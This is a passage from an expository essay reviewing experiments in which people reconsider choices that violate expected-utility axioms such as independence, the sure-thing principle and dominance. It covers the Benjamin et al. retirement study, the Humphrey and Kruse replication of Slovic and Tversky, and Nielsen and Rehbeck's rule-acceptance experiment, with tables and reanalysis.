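2. The same choice with the rest of the tree greyed out, as things that could have happened but did not.
3. Both age-50 choices, made in advance without knowing which will arise, with option A greyed out.
4. The whole tree, starting with the choice between A and B.
5. Pairs of complete plans, drawn on the tree.
6. The same pairs as two-stage lotteries.
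7. The same pairs as one-stage lotteries, with the probabilities multiplied out.

Each of the six steps from one frame to the next has a requirement that the answer stay the same. Benjamin and colleagues prove that these requirements, together with transitivity (no cycles of preference) and two technical assumptions they did not test, are equivalent to expected utility theory for choices over time. The six requirements replace independence, which the researchers thought was too hard for an untrained person to judge all at once.

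For example, the plans BDE and BDF both lead to D after a bad result. After a good one, BDE pays $150,000 and BDF leads to the gamble F. In the notation used earlier for independence, *p* is the $150,000, *q* is F and *r* is D, so BDE is a half-and-half mix of *p* and *r*, and BDF is the same mix of *q* and *r*. Someone who obeys independence must therefore choose between BDE and BDF in frame 7 the same way she chooses between E and F in frame 1. If she doesn't, her answers in the frames in between show the step at which her choice changes.

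Some steps change more than the wording. Frame 4, for example, adds an option to refuse the risk. A student could have a reason to answer such frames differently, as Frisch's students did when they said that a tennis club fee should matter.

### What the students saw and what they could change

The students first answered 36 screens of questions. A computer program then displayed together any two answers that conflicted across neighbouring frames. At the top, the student read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. The student then had to say whether the situations were "different enough that it makes sense to have different choices" or whether the choices should be the same.

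Students who wanted different choices kept both and gave a reason. Students who wanted the same choice picked the one that better represented their preference. They could still keep both answers at that point, or swap them, which also left the conflict in place. Anyone who made a change previewed it, confirmed it and gave a reason.

The researchers also included a random quarter of the pairs on which a student's answers already agreed, so about half of these screens contained no conflict. They never stated a general rule, because they think such a rule is tempting to accept once it is stated. They criticize an experiment by the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck on these grounds.

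A separate screen dealt with cycles, such as choosing BDF over BDE, BDE over BCF, and BCF over BDF. Students could rank the options or tick a box to refuse to rank them. To make refusing seem acceptable, the researchers had earlier told them about Ian Trantivi, a game-show winner whose preferences among three piles of prizes formed a cycle. Just over half the students said they could imagine feeling like him about some choices. In each session, students worked through the conflicts, then the cycles, then both again.

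### From first answers to revised ones: BDE against BDF

In frame 6, a student sees that both plans have a 50% chance of leading to D and differ only in what happens otherwise. Multiplying the probabilities gives the lotteries in frame 7.

| Plan | $52,000 | $108,000 | $150,000 | $225,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDE | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| BDF | 25% | 50% | 0 | 25% |

BDF pays more on average ($123,250 against $115,000) but is riskier. The part the plans share is harder to spot here because BDF's 50 per cent chance of $108,000 combines two ways of getting that amount. Across all the sets of amounts, 25 per cent of students chose one of the plans (apparently BDE) in frame 6 and 43 per cent chose it in frame 7. The same students answered both questions, so at least 18 per cent of them gave conflicting answers.

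Suppose a student chose BDF in frame 6 and BDE in frame 7. She then sees both choices on one screen and can make them match by choosing BDF in both frames or BDE in both. In the 2020 version, Benjamin and colleagues count what students did in this position, pooling all pairs of plans and all amounts. When the riskier answer was in frame 6, students chose the riskier answer in both frames in 33 per cent of confrontations and the safer answer in both in 16 per cent. They changed nothing in 45 per cent and swapped their answers in 6 per cent. When the riskier answer was in frame 7, they settled on it in 25 per cent of confrontations and on the safer answer in 20 per cent, and changed nothing in 49 per cent.

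### How much of the conflict went away

In April 2014 the researchers tested 275 of the 596 students, and 237 of them returned for a second session two to four weeks later. The table gives the percentage of possible conflicts that occurred among those 237. Random answers would produce about 50 per cent.

| Answers should be the same whether the student... | Frames | First session, start | First session, end | Second session, start | Second session, end |
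|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sees a choice alone or with what might have happened | 1 and 2 | 12.9 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| has reached the choice or is planning for it | 2 and 3 | 12.3 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| could or could not have taken option A | 3 and 4 | 13.9 | 17.2 | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| builds a plan or compares finished plans | 4 and 5 | 24.1 | 14.5 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| sees plans on the tree or as two-stage lotteries | 5 and 6 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
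| sees two-stage or one-stage lotteries | 6 and 7 | 26.1 | 10.4 | 18.3 | 8.9 |
| All six requirements | | 22.4 | 11.0 | 15.1 | 8.4 |

The median student began with six conflicts and finished the second session with one. A third of the students finished with none, up from 4 per cent, and a small group had most of the remaining conflicts.

Students often declined to change their answers, which these totals do not show. When shown a conflict, they made their answers agree 46 per cent of the time. The average fell as far as it did because they saw the same conflicts again in later rounds. When they left a conflict alone, they said in 57 per cent of cases that the situations were different enough to justify different answers, which Benjamin and colleagues read as rejecting the requirement. In another 25 per cent, they said some of the options were equally good.

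When students revised their choices, they said 46 per cent of the time that they had made a mistake and 38 per cent of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count both replies as accepting the requirement. The second reply fits less well, since the experiment could just as easily have created the new preference.

When students' answers already agreed, they kept them in agreement 98 per cent of the time, so being asked to reconsider doesn't make people change answers at random. But students who wanted to look consistent would also leave matching answers alone. This check therefore can't show whether students had that motive.

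Cycles fell even more, from 38 per cent of those possible to 5 per cent. Much of that drop follows from the method, because ranking the options from first to last always removes the cycle, and students agreed to do so 73 per cent of the time. Better evidence comes from the start of the second session, when students had not yet ranked anything in that session but produced 0.8 cycles on average, down from 1.1 at the start of the first.

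### The requirement that did not take hold

Conflicts between frames 3 and 4 were about as common at the end as at the beginning. The researchers call the requirement Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices. (The introduction to the 2021 revision gives the name of the requirement linking frames 1 and 2 by mistake, but conflicts of that kind fell sharply.)

A student planning for a bad result chooses between C's certain $72,000 and D's even chance of $52,000 or $108,000. In frame 3 there is no option A. In frame 4 she has just turned down $100,000 for certain, and only D gives her a chance of ending up with more than that. Benjamin and colleagues analysed a model in which a forgone sure sum becomes the reference point, which predicts riskier choices in frame 4. When students' reconsidered choices differed between the two frames, they were riskier in frame 4 about as often as in frame 3, so the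 model doesn't explain them. The paper's 2020 abstract linked the exception to regret, and its 2021 abstract linked it to "a counterfactual reference point". Both versions suggest that some students may really want to break this requirement.

The procedure may also be part of the explanation. The figures in the 2020 version imply that students who saw a conflict between frames 3 and 4 made their answers agree about 49 per cent of the time, slightly more often than for conflicts in general. Yet the share of such conflicts rose during the first session, so students must have created new ones while fixing others. For instance, changing an answer in frame 4 to match frame 5 can break its match with frame 3. The students who kept these conflicts also gave much the same reasons as those who kept other kinds. The persistence of these conflicts is therefore weak evidence that people reject this requirement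 more firmly than the others.

### Which answer won, and what happened to risk aversion

The researchers expected students to move towards the answers they had given in the simplest frames, which they took to be frame 1 for single choices and frame 7 for complete plans. They found no sign of this. According to the counts in the 2020 version, when students made frames 6 and 7 agree, they kept their answer to frame 6 about 58 per cent of the time.

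The riskiness of an answer mattered more than its frame. Across all the conflicts in which one answer was riskier, students settled on that answer about 28 per cent of the time and on the safer one about 19 per cent. The exception was again the step between frames 3 and 4, where they more often settled on the safer answer. The hint the researchers saw in 2020 that people moved towards frame 4 rested on two differences of one percentage point. In the same table, when frame 4 held the riskier answer and frame 3 the safer, students took the safer one 33 per cent of the time and the riskier one 14 per cent. The 2021 revision concludes that no frame predicts what people will choose after reconsidering.

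To measure caution, the researchers assumed that each person has a constant relative risk aversion, written γ. The utility of spending *c* a year is then

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

or ln *c* if γ = 1, and a higher γ means more caution. With the amounts above, a person with γ of about 1.58 finds E and F equally good. Someone with γ = 1 values F as much as a certain $156,000 and prefers it to E's $150,000, while someone with γ = 3 takes E. In the model, a student takes the safer option when

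ln γ + ε ≥ ln γ*,

where γ* is the value at which the two options are equally good and ε is a random error, drawn afresh for each question.

In the 2021 estimates, which pool frames 5 to 7, the average student has a γ of about 0.67, and reconsidering did not detectably change that average. The variance of the error fell by about 70 per cent between the first answers and the last. A typical error multiplied or divided a student's apparent γ by roughly 13 at first and by roughly 4 at the end. The study can't establish whether students also became more alike, because its estimates of how much they differ are too imprecise.

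The model explains the students' move towards riskier answers by a drop in errors, with no change in their estimated risk aversion, γ. With a γ as low as 0.67, the average student should take the riskier option in every question, so the model attributes most safe choices to error. Benjamin and colleagues warn that this explanation holds only if their model is right. The model also assumes that everyone obeys expected utility theory, so it would treat even a deliberate violation like Allais's as a random error.

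Accounts of this result differ. The 2020 version of the paper gives lower and much less precise estimates of γ, also without a systematic change. Benjamin (2022), in an abstract for a talk also titled *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, reports that 601 students were less risk averse after they reconsidered, but the abstract seems to describe an earlier draft. Kimball (2020), in a blog post about the paper titled *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball*, writes that grouping or separating the risks changed individuals' choices but made little systematic difference to measured risk aversion. If so, showing people their inconsistent choices does little to improve an estimate of average risk aversion, but does more to improve advice for one person, whose first answers are very noisy.

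### Using the revised answers for advice

The case for basing advice or policy on the revised answers depends on the assumption that reconsidered choices better indicate what a person would choose after full deliberation and without errors of thought. Benjamin and colleagues made this assumption in 2020, but not for every revision, since people also revise good plans when a temptation draws near. They were more guarded in the 2021 version, acknowledging that moving part of the way towards ideal conditions might not bring choices closer to the ideal ones. As partial reassurance, they noted that choices did not change direction in further rounds of reconsideration.

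The second session provides some evidence for the assumption. Across the two sessions, 68 per cent of students' initial choices matched, compared with 72 per cent of their final choices and about 49 per cent expected by chance. Among students who faced the same amounts both times, the match was 73 per cent for initial choices and 78 per cent for final ones. Students who were only making their answers consistent could have settled on a different consistent set in each session. But these increases are small compared with the drop in conflicts. The researchers also suggest that students returned with fewer conflicts because they had learned to try harder to avoid them, which is different from learning what they want.

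Several features of the study limit how far it can guide real savers. The students were 21 on average and imagined a retirement more than 40 years away. They received $40.25 a session whatever they chose. The researchers used imaginary money because people's choices over small real prizes mainly reveal dislike of losses, and little about their attitudes to risking a whole retirement income. Most of the 596 students attended only once, and some old conflicts had reappeared among those who returned. Conflicts were still declining after eight rounds over two sessions, so the final answers were not settled.

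Benjamin and colleagues also regret two details that may have pushed students towards consistency. The confrontation screen used the word "but", which hints at an error, and they would replace it with "and". The options also kept the same letters in every frame, so a student could make her answers agree just by matching BDF to BDF. They propose giving the options different letters in different frames, and checking whether people's real financial decisions later follow their revised answers.

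In 2026 economics catalogues still listed the study by Benjamin and colleagues only as a working paper. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (Kimball, Reck and colleagues, 2024), a related later paper, also estimates risk aversion from hypothetical choices and accounts statistically for errors in people's answers.

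## Giving people an argument against the choice they made

The students in the retirement study saw that their answers conflicted, but nobody explained why the answers ought to agree. Savage had an explanation when he reconsidered his own choices, because he had worked out the ticket table. In several experiments, ordinary participants received that reasoning, and sometimes Allais's reply, before choosing again. An argument can point out something a person missed, such as the shared tickets. People may also follow an argument because a researcher presented it, so most of these experiments include arguments on both sides.

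### Interviews, discussions and written replies

Kenneth MacCrimmon published the first such experiment in 1968. He gave 38 business people a set of problems presented as simple financial decisions, each testing a different postulate of decision theory. To test independence, he used a variant of Allais's problems. As Mongin describes it, participants chose and then read two "prepared answers", supposedly written by people in a similar experiment. One answer was to take the risky option in both problems, justified by a paraphrase of independence. The other was the Allais pattern, justified by the appeal of certainty. Participants wrote down which answer they preferred and why. MacCrimmon repeated the sequence twice with small changes, then interviewed everyone in person to check that they had understood and to ask what they thought of the competing reasons.

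By the time of the interviews, participants had moved towards independence. Mongin sees several problems with taking this as support for independence. An interviewer may persuade participants while meaning only to clarify a point. MacCrimmon tied the prizes to events, as Savage did with his tickets, which changes the rule under test from independence to something closer to the sure-thing principle. He also did not report how many of those who moved gave reasons that fitted their new choices.

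In 1974 Herbert Moskowitz used the same sequence of choices, arguments and further reflection, but participants discussed the problems freely among themselves instead of with an interviewer. He also compared several ways of displaying the problems. Participants' choices again moved towards expected utility, though a sizeable share kept the Allais pattern.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, also published in 1974. They stated the problems in terms of probabilities alone and gave 29 people an argument against their own answers. Those who had obeyed the rule read an argument in Allais's style, and those who had broken it read one in Savage's. Everyone then chose again. This time the arguments produced no general move towards the rule, and 17 of the 29 (59 per cent) finished with the Allais pattern. Because the group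 was so small, this result is compatible with a true share between about 39 and 76 per cent. The choices were also hypothetical.

People moved towards the rule in the two experiments where they talked the problems over, but not in the one where they read alone. Conversation might help people understand independence, or it might make them more reluctant to defend an unusual choice in front of others. The three experiments also differed in their participants and problems, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

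In Slovic and Tversky's second experiment, 39 other people rated the two arguments before making any choices. The ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, yet the choices that followed clearly conformed to expected utility. Mongin thinks Slovic and Tversky did not know how to reconcile this with their first experiment. Savage's argument may have made the shared outcomes obvious, and people may then have ignored those outcomes when choosing, even if they found Allais's reasons more attractive.

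Milton Friedman and Savage argued in 1952 that people would not deliberately violate a rule they find appealing, so the appeal of the axioms is indirect evidence for expected utility theory. The economist Chris Starmer objected in 2005 that their inference needs a further premise, backed by evidence, that people act on the rules they approve of. Slovic and Tversky's raters seem to have approved of one argument and acted on the other.

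### Using the direction of change as evidence

Slovic and Tversky also discussed the idea that people accept Savage's axiom more readily the better they understand it. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West built a method on this idea in *Discrepancies between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making and the Understanding/Acceptance Principle* (1999). Suppose theorists disagree about whether A or B is the right answer to a problem. Researchers can explain to each person the argument for the answer they didn't choose. If many people switch from B to A and few switch the other way, Stanovich and West take this as a clue that A is the better answer.

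They looked for a second clue in differences between people. If people who score higher on tests of cognitive ability give answer A more often, and explanations also move other people towards A, both clues support A. On several classic problems from the psychology of judgment, though not all, both clues supported the textbook answer.

The method assumes that people change their choices because they understand more. How many change also depends on how much each argument adds to what they already know. Savage's argument is new to most readers, since hardly anyone draws up a ticket table when first reading Allais's problems. The appeal of a certain fortune is obvious, so an argument that spells it out may persuade few people because they have already taken it into account. Savage's argument could then persuade more people even if the two were equally good.

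Cognitive ability has a similar weakness as a clue. Students with higher ability may be more likely to have seen the textbook answer in a course. They may also be consistent for reasons unrelated to the quality of their first answer, as with the keen thinkers in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment, who noticed the repetition.

### The same test with 147 people and real money

The economists Humphrey and Kruse published a large replication of Slovic and Tversky's first experiment online in 2023 and in print in 2024, almost half a century after the original. They recruited 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück and ran the sessions online during the pandemic. Each participant made 30 choices between lotteries in random order, and two of these formed an Allais pair. In each problem of the pair, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever lottery the person chose, so the choice mattered only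 if one of the first 25 tickets was drawn. Humphrey and Kruse took the other 28 problems from well-known earlier experiments to check that people behaved online much as they do in a laboratory. In nine of twelve tests on these problems, participants violated expected utility as predicted.

Participants then saw the Allais pair again next to their own answers. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. The researchers presented the arguments as the views of "some economists" and told participants they didn't have to follow them. Participants then made the two choices again. At the end, each participant received the prize from one of their 32 choices, which the computer picked at random. Earnings averaged €13.05, including €5 for taking part.

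The table reconstructs what happened from the published counts.

| First answers | Argument read | People | Consistent afterwards | Allais pattern afterwards | Reverse pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (both safe or both risky) | Allais's | 87 | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Inconsistent | Savage's | 60 | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| Total | | 147 | 86 | 50 | 11 |

Sixty people violated the principle before the arguments and 61 did so afterwards, about 41 per cent both times. Before the arguments, violations split roughly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, so this group had shown no systematic Allais paradox. Afterwards, 50 people gave the Allais pattern and 11 the reverse. Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right and that it can be reasonable to violate the principle.

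The experiment's design made some of this shift likely. Every participant read an argument for consistency or for the Allais pattern, and the reverse pattern became less common. Nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern because Humphrey and Kruse know of none. They acknowledge that presenting arguments in this way can favour the result they found.

### Which argument was more persuasive

Humphrey and Kruse also claim that Allais's argument was systematically more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people moved from consistent answers to the Allais pattern and only 16 moved the other way. That difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.029).

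But 87 people read Allais's argument, while only about 33 to 38 began with the Allais pattern and read Savage's. Of these, 17 kept the pattern and 16 became consistent. A few more may have switched to the reverse pattern, but the two kinds of violation were too evenly balanced at the start for there to have been many more than five. We can work out the shares persuaded from these figures.

| Argument and readers | Number of readers | Moved to the answers it supports | Share |
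|---|---|---|---|
| Allais's, read by people with consistent answers | 87 | 31 | 36% |
| Savage's, read by everyone with inconsistent answers | 60 | 32 | 53% |
| Savage's, read by people with the Allais pattern | 33 to 38 | 16 | 42–48% |
| Savage's, read by people with the reverse pattern | 22 to 27 | 16 | 59–73% |

Savage's argument persuaded at least as large a share of its readers as Allais's did. Of the 120 people in the relevant groups, 47 changed their answers. If the two arguments had been equally persuasive, about 34 of those 47 would have moved to the Allais pattern and 13 away from it, but the actual figures were 31 and 16. Humphrey and Kruse tested whether more people moved one way than the other, not whether one argument persuaded a larger share of its readers.

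The figures do not establish that Savage's argument was stronger either. Among people on the two sides of the Allais pattern, the gap between 36 per cent and 42–48 per cent could easily be due to chance. Across all readers the gap is larger (53 against 36 per cent) and statistically reliable, but much of it comes from people who had given the reverse pattern, which nobody defends. Readers' first answers also determined which group they were in. People who answered carelessly are more likely to have been inconsistent, and may have been less attached to the answers they gave up.

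Careless changes can also look like persuasion by Savage, because someone with the Allais pattern who changes one answer at random always becomes consistent. If a consistent person changes one answer at random, they are equally likely to end up with the Allais pattern or its reverse. Of the 87 consistent people, 2 moved to the reverse pattern, which suggests that random changes explain about 2 of the 31 moves to the Allais pattern. If people with the Allais pattern made random changes equally often, those changes would explain about 3 of Savage's 32 converts. These estimates are rough, because Allais's argument may have steered people away from the reverse pattern, and because the experiment had no group that chose again without reading anything.

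Group sizes also help to explain why the total number of violations hardly changed. Let *a* be the share of consistent people who become inconsistent (33 of 87, or 0.38) and *b* the share of inconsistent people who become consistent (32 of 60, or 0.53). The two flows cancel out when the share of violators, *v*, satisfies

*a*(1 − *v*) = *bv*, so that *v* = *a* / (*a* + *b*) ≈ 0.42.

About 41 per cent of the participants happened to start with inconsistent answers. If 60 per cent had, the same rates of switching would have cut that share to about 43 per cent, and the experiment would have seemed to support Savage. If only 20 per cent had, the share would have doubled to about 40 per cent. The stable total is therefore weak evidence that arguments leave people's respect for the principle unchanged, since each argument changed the minds of many of its readers.

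### What the people who did not move may have thought

Humphrey and Kruse considered whether participants had simply gone along with whatever they read. They argue that people who only wanted to comply would have switched equally often after either argument, whereas 53 per cent switched after Savage's and 36 per cent after Allais's. This rules out compliance as the sole cause, but it could still explain some of the switching. Kruse's 2022 doctoral thesis has better evidence. It compared people who read only the argument against their own answers with people who read both arguments. Whether people switched did not depend on whether they had read one argument or both.

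The 17 people who kept the Allais pattern after reading Savage's case most resemble Allais himself. They seem to have broken the rule on purpose, but nobody asked them whether they rejected it. Humphrey and Kruse suggest that some may have persisted only because they did not understand the explanation. About three times as many people, 54, kept their consistent answers after reading Allais's case. The counts of who switched also group two safe choices with two risky choices, so they do not show which of their two answers people changed when Savage's case persuaded them.

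Humphrey and Kruse argue that nudges towards the sure-thing principle cannot be defended in the usual way, as saving people from their own errors. The figures support a narrower conclusion, that such a nudge would suit some of the people who broke the principle and override others. About half of them changed their answers after reading the case for it, and about half did not. Even those who changed had read only Savage's argument for the principle, and none against it.

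The size of the prizes matters too. Allais defended his pattern for choices involving fortunes, but these participants earned about €13 on average, so it is a little surprising that his argument swayed more than a third of its readers. Humphrey and Kruse used only one set of prizes and probabilities, and they warn that the Allais pattern is known to appear and disappear as these change.

### Further rules

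In the 2024 paper Humphrey and Kruse announced a second experiment with the same design, this time on the other problem for which Allais is known, the common ratio effect. In a standard version, people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and most take the certain sum. They then choose between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, and most take the larger prize. The second problem only divides both probabilities by four. If *u*($0) = 0, preferring the certain sum means that

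*u*($3,000) > 0.80 *u*($4,000),

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 *u*($3,000) > 0.20 *u*($4,000),

which contradicts the second choice. Independence covers this case because each option in the second problem mixes an option from the first with a 75 per cent chance of nothing. There is no certain prize left in the second problem, so Allais's point about the special value of certainty applies here too.

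Their follow-up, *The normative force of Savage's axiom and the Allais paradoxes*, appeared in 2025. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) describes both papers as large replications and extensions of Slovic and Tversky. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reviews both papers and reports that participants often kept choices that broke the rules and considered them reasonable in context. This is compatible with the rates calculated above, since an argument can change half of its readers' answers and still leave many violations.

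Humphrey also applied the design to choices over time in a 2022 working paper with Meickmann. The paper is about stationarity, the rule that a preference between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later should not change when both are delayed by the same amount. The results resembled those for the Allais problems, which is some reason to think that the arguments pull people in both directions outside lotteries too. But the study has the same problem with unequal groups.

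### Explaining the Ellsberg paradox

Allais's problems state every probability, but in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg studied choices in which some probabilities are unknown. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person draws one ball and wins $100 if its color matches the bet.

| | 30 red balls | Black balls (number unknown) | Yellow balls (number unknown) |
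|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| First choice: bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Second choice: bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Second choice: bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. Both bets have a known chance of winning, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90, and psychologists call the dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. But within each choice, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. Under the sure-thing principle, people should therefore ignore the yellow balls, and without them the two choices are identical. Betting on red in the first choice suggests that a person thinks red is more likely than black, but betting on black or yellow in the second suggests the opposite.

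Ellsberg also described how colleagues reacted when they checked their own answers against Savage's axioms. Some violated the axioms cheerfully. Others did so with regret but kept their choices, and a few, such as the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, felt guilty and went back to analyse the problem further. These were experts Ellsberg knew, so his account can't establish how common each reaction is. Still, people who understood the axioms thoroughly reached different conclusions, as Savage and Allais had.

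Jia, Furlong and colleagues (2020) tried to teach people out of ambiguity aversion in *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion*. Participants chose repeatedly between a reference lottery with a 50 per cent chance of winning and another that paid more, but whose chance of winning was either lower or partly hidden. The researchers set up the lotteries so that avoiding those with partly hidden chances reduced a person's earnings. Two groups then learned about the Ellsberg paradox and how their own choices had reduced their earnings. One group worked out the true chances of winning in the lotteries with partly hidden chances, and the other watched someone else do the calculation. A third group had a lesson on an unrelated error, the neglect of base rates (ignoring how common something is in general when judging a particular case), before all three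 groups chose again.

Learning about the paradox made people more willing to take the hidden lotteries, but it did not remove their aversion. The unrelated lesson served as a control, which Humphrey and Kruse's experiment lacked, to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of choosing a second time. Participants who learned about the paradox also became more willing to take lotteries with known but lower chances, although the lesson did not cover those. Jia and colleagues think these participants applied what they had learned to a type of decision where it did not belong.

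That side effect makes it harder to interpret the change as a correction. If participants had grasped only the point about hidden probabilities, their attitude to known risks should have stayed the same. Some may have learned something simpler, such as that caution costs money. The lesson also differed from Savage's argument. Jia and colleagues could calculate which choices earned more, so participants who changed were partly learning a fact about the lotteries in front of them. Nobody can make a similar calculation for someone who prefers a certain million to a gamble with a higher average payoff, and in Ellsberg's own urn no one knows how many balls are black. Even with the calculation, participants gave up only some of their aversion.

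## Asking people which rules they want, then showing them where they broke them

Participants who change their choices after a researcher argues for a rule may only be deferring to the researcher. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by having participants "give themselves advice". They first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They then gave them lotteries on which many people break those rules, and showed them each case where they had broken a rule they had accepted.

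Participants who resolved a conflict between a rule and their lottery choices usually changed the choices and kept the rule. Two later studies suggest that this holds for fewer rules and fewer people than the averages imply.

### Six rules and their opposites

The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a picture in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. A lottery could pay from $0 to $30, and participants did not know which lotteries the circles represented. For each rule, they decided whether to let a computer apply it and choose for them or to choose for themselves. Under transitivity, for example, the computer would pick A over C for anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C.

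At the end of each session, a dice roll selected one decision to pay out, so accepting a bad rule could cost participants money. Participants were told to accept a rule only if it would always give them their favourite option. Someone who liked a rule in most cases but wanted exceptions should therefore have turned it down.

For each of the six rules, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a control rule with the same "if" part and the opposite conclusion. Control transitivity picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Control consistency gives people whichever lottery they did not choose the first time. Six meaningless rules about unrelated lotteries made the pairs harder to spot. The last two columns show the percentage of participants who accepted each rule and its control rule.

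| Rule | What it requires | Accepted the rule | Accepted the control rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | If one lottery gives at least as good a chance as another of beating every amount, choose it | 90 | 9 |
| Consistency | Make the same choice when the same question comes up again | 85 | 5 |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83 | 11 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 83 | 12 |
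| Independence | If you choose A over B, choose a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C | 83 | 14 |
| Branch independence | If two mixtures share a part, swapping it for another shared part should not change your choice | 82 | 15 |

(The Allais pattern breaks branch independence. The shared part is the 89 tickets that Savage set aside.)

The gap between the last two columns shows that participants did not simply accept whatever the researchers put in front of them. It is weaker evidence of how strongly they believed in the rules, because the control rules were meant to be unattractive. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that this makes the 85 per cent hard to interpret, except by comparison with the option of choosing for oneself. Turning a rule down is also ambiguous, because someone may agree with the rule, expect to follow it anyway, and see no reason to hand the choice to a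 computer. In a separate group who had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, more people accepted the rules, and more accepted the control rules too.

The instructions may have slightly favored independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck say that none of the tested rules appeared in them. But the instructions, reprinted in their online appendix, explain mixtures with an example of independence for one set of proportions, in which someone who prefers black to grey is given a mix of black and white rather than the same mix of grey and white. In another example, which the instructions describe as desirable to many people, someone with the same preference is given a mix of black and grey rather than grey alone. That also follows from independence, with grey as the third lottery.

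### Lotteries that lead people to break the rules

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had adapted from earlier experiments to produce as many violations as possible. One test of independence was the common ratio problem with prizes of $10 and $13.50.

The tests of dominance relied on a trick of presentation. In one of them, participants compared these two lists:

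- **Lottery A:** 10 per cent chance of $1.25, 5 per cent chance of $9, 85 per cent chance of $9.75.
- **Lottery B:** 5 per cent chance of $1.25, 5 per cent chance of $1.50, 90 per cent chance of $9.75.

A looks better when compared with B line by line, because its middle prize is $9 and B's is $1.50. Assigning the prizes to 100 tickets shows that B is never worse.

| | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–10 | Tickets 11–15 | Tickets 16–100 |
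|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $1.25 | $1.25 | $9 | $9.75 |
| Lottery B | $1.25 | $1.50 | $9.75 | $9.75 |

Of the roughly 99 people who had accepted dominance, 59 chose A. Overall, accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it in 30 per cent of tests, compared with 24 per cent for those who had turned it down, a difference that could be due to chance.

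### Settling 468 conflicts

In the last part, a computer showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own lottery choices. For example, a participant who had accepted the irrelevant alternatives rule might choose a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but choose the chance of $6 when the $7 option was removed. The $7 option is a decoy, plainly worse than the $10 option, and can make the $10 option look good. The screen showed the rule, both choices in the colours of the rule's picture, and a short explanation of why the rule implied a different choice. The participant could then change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

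The next table shows what participants did, as a percentage of conflicts. In the remaining few per cent, they did both, or changed their choices and still broke the rule. The last two columns give the same figures for people who accepted a control rule and then broke it.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Control rule: conflicts | Control rule: changed lottery choices to fit |
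|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 43 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 | 42 | 14 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 | 22 | 0 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 | 8 | 25 |
| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 29 | 24 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 | 16 | 44 |
| All | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 | 124 | 20 |

Overall, participants changed their lottery choices in 47 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of these violations were mistakes in the lottery choice. The overall figures depend heavily on dominance, which produced 41 per cent of the conflicts because it had four tests and a misleading layout. Weighting each rule equally raises the share of changed lottery choices to about 57 per cent. The share for individual rules ranged from 29 to 79 per cent, so neither average describes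 a typical rule.

Allais had argued that people accept the axioms only because they do not see what the axioms imply. These participants saw that a rule they had accepted conflicted with their own choices, and they seldom gave up the rule. For independence, however, they dropped the rule about half as often as they changed their choices, and most often they did neither.

Participants accepted dominance more often than any other rule but corrected their violations of it least often. Small losses do not seem to explain this. Participants corrected 34 per cent of violations in the example above, where choosing A cost 5 cents on average, and only 25 per cent in the dominance test with the largest average loss, $1.36. It is also hard to think of a good reason for preferring A. Many participants probably did not understand the explanation, which presented dominance as a rule about mixing coloured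 circles. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that participants revised least often for the three rules that involve mixtures, and that they cannot tell from their data whether participants disliked these rules or found them hard to understand.

Participants could also leave a conflict unresolved without losing money. The computer would apply an accepted rule to other lotteries, and any lottery choice could be paid as it stood, so a participant could keep both the rule for unknown cases and her own choice for this one. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler have argued that a general rule and a particular choice can conflict without the person giving up either for good, and the payment scheme allowed for that. Even so, for each rule, just under half of participants ranked having their revised choices count above receiving an extra $1.

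Nielsen and Rehbeck do not report whether revised choices were more or less cautious than the original ones, because they chose their lotteries to produce rule violations, not to measure attitudes to risk. They report how often people moved towards a rule, but not which of two conflicting lottery choices people gave up.

### What the control rules add

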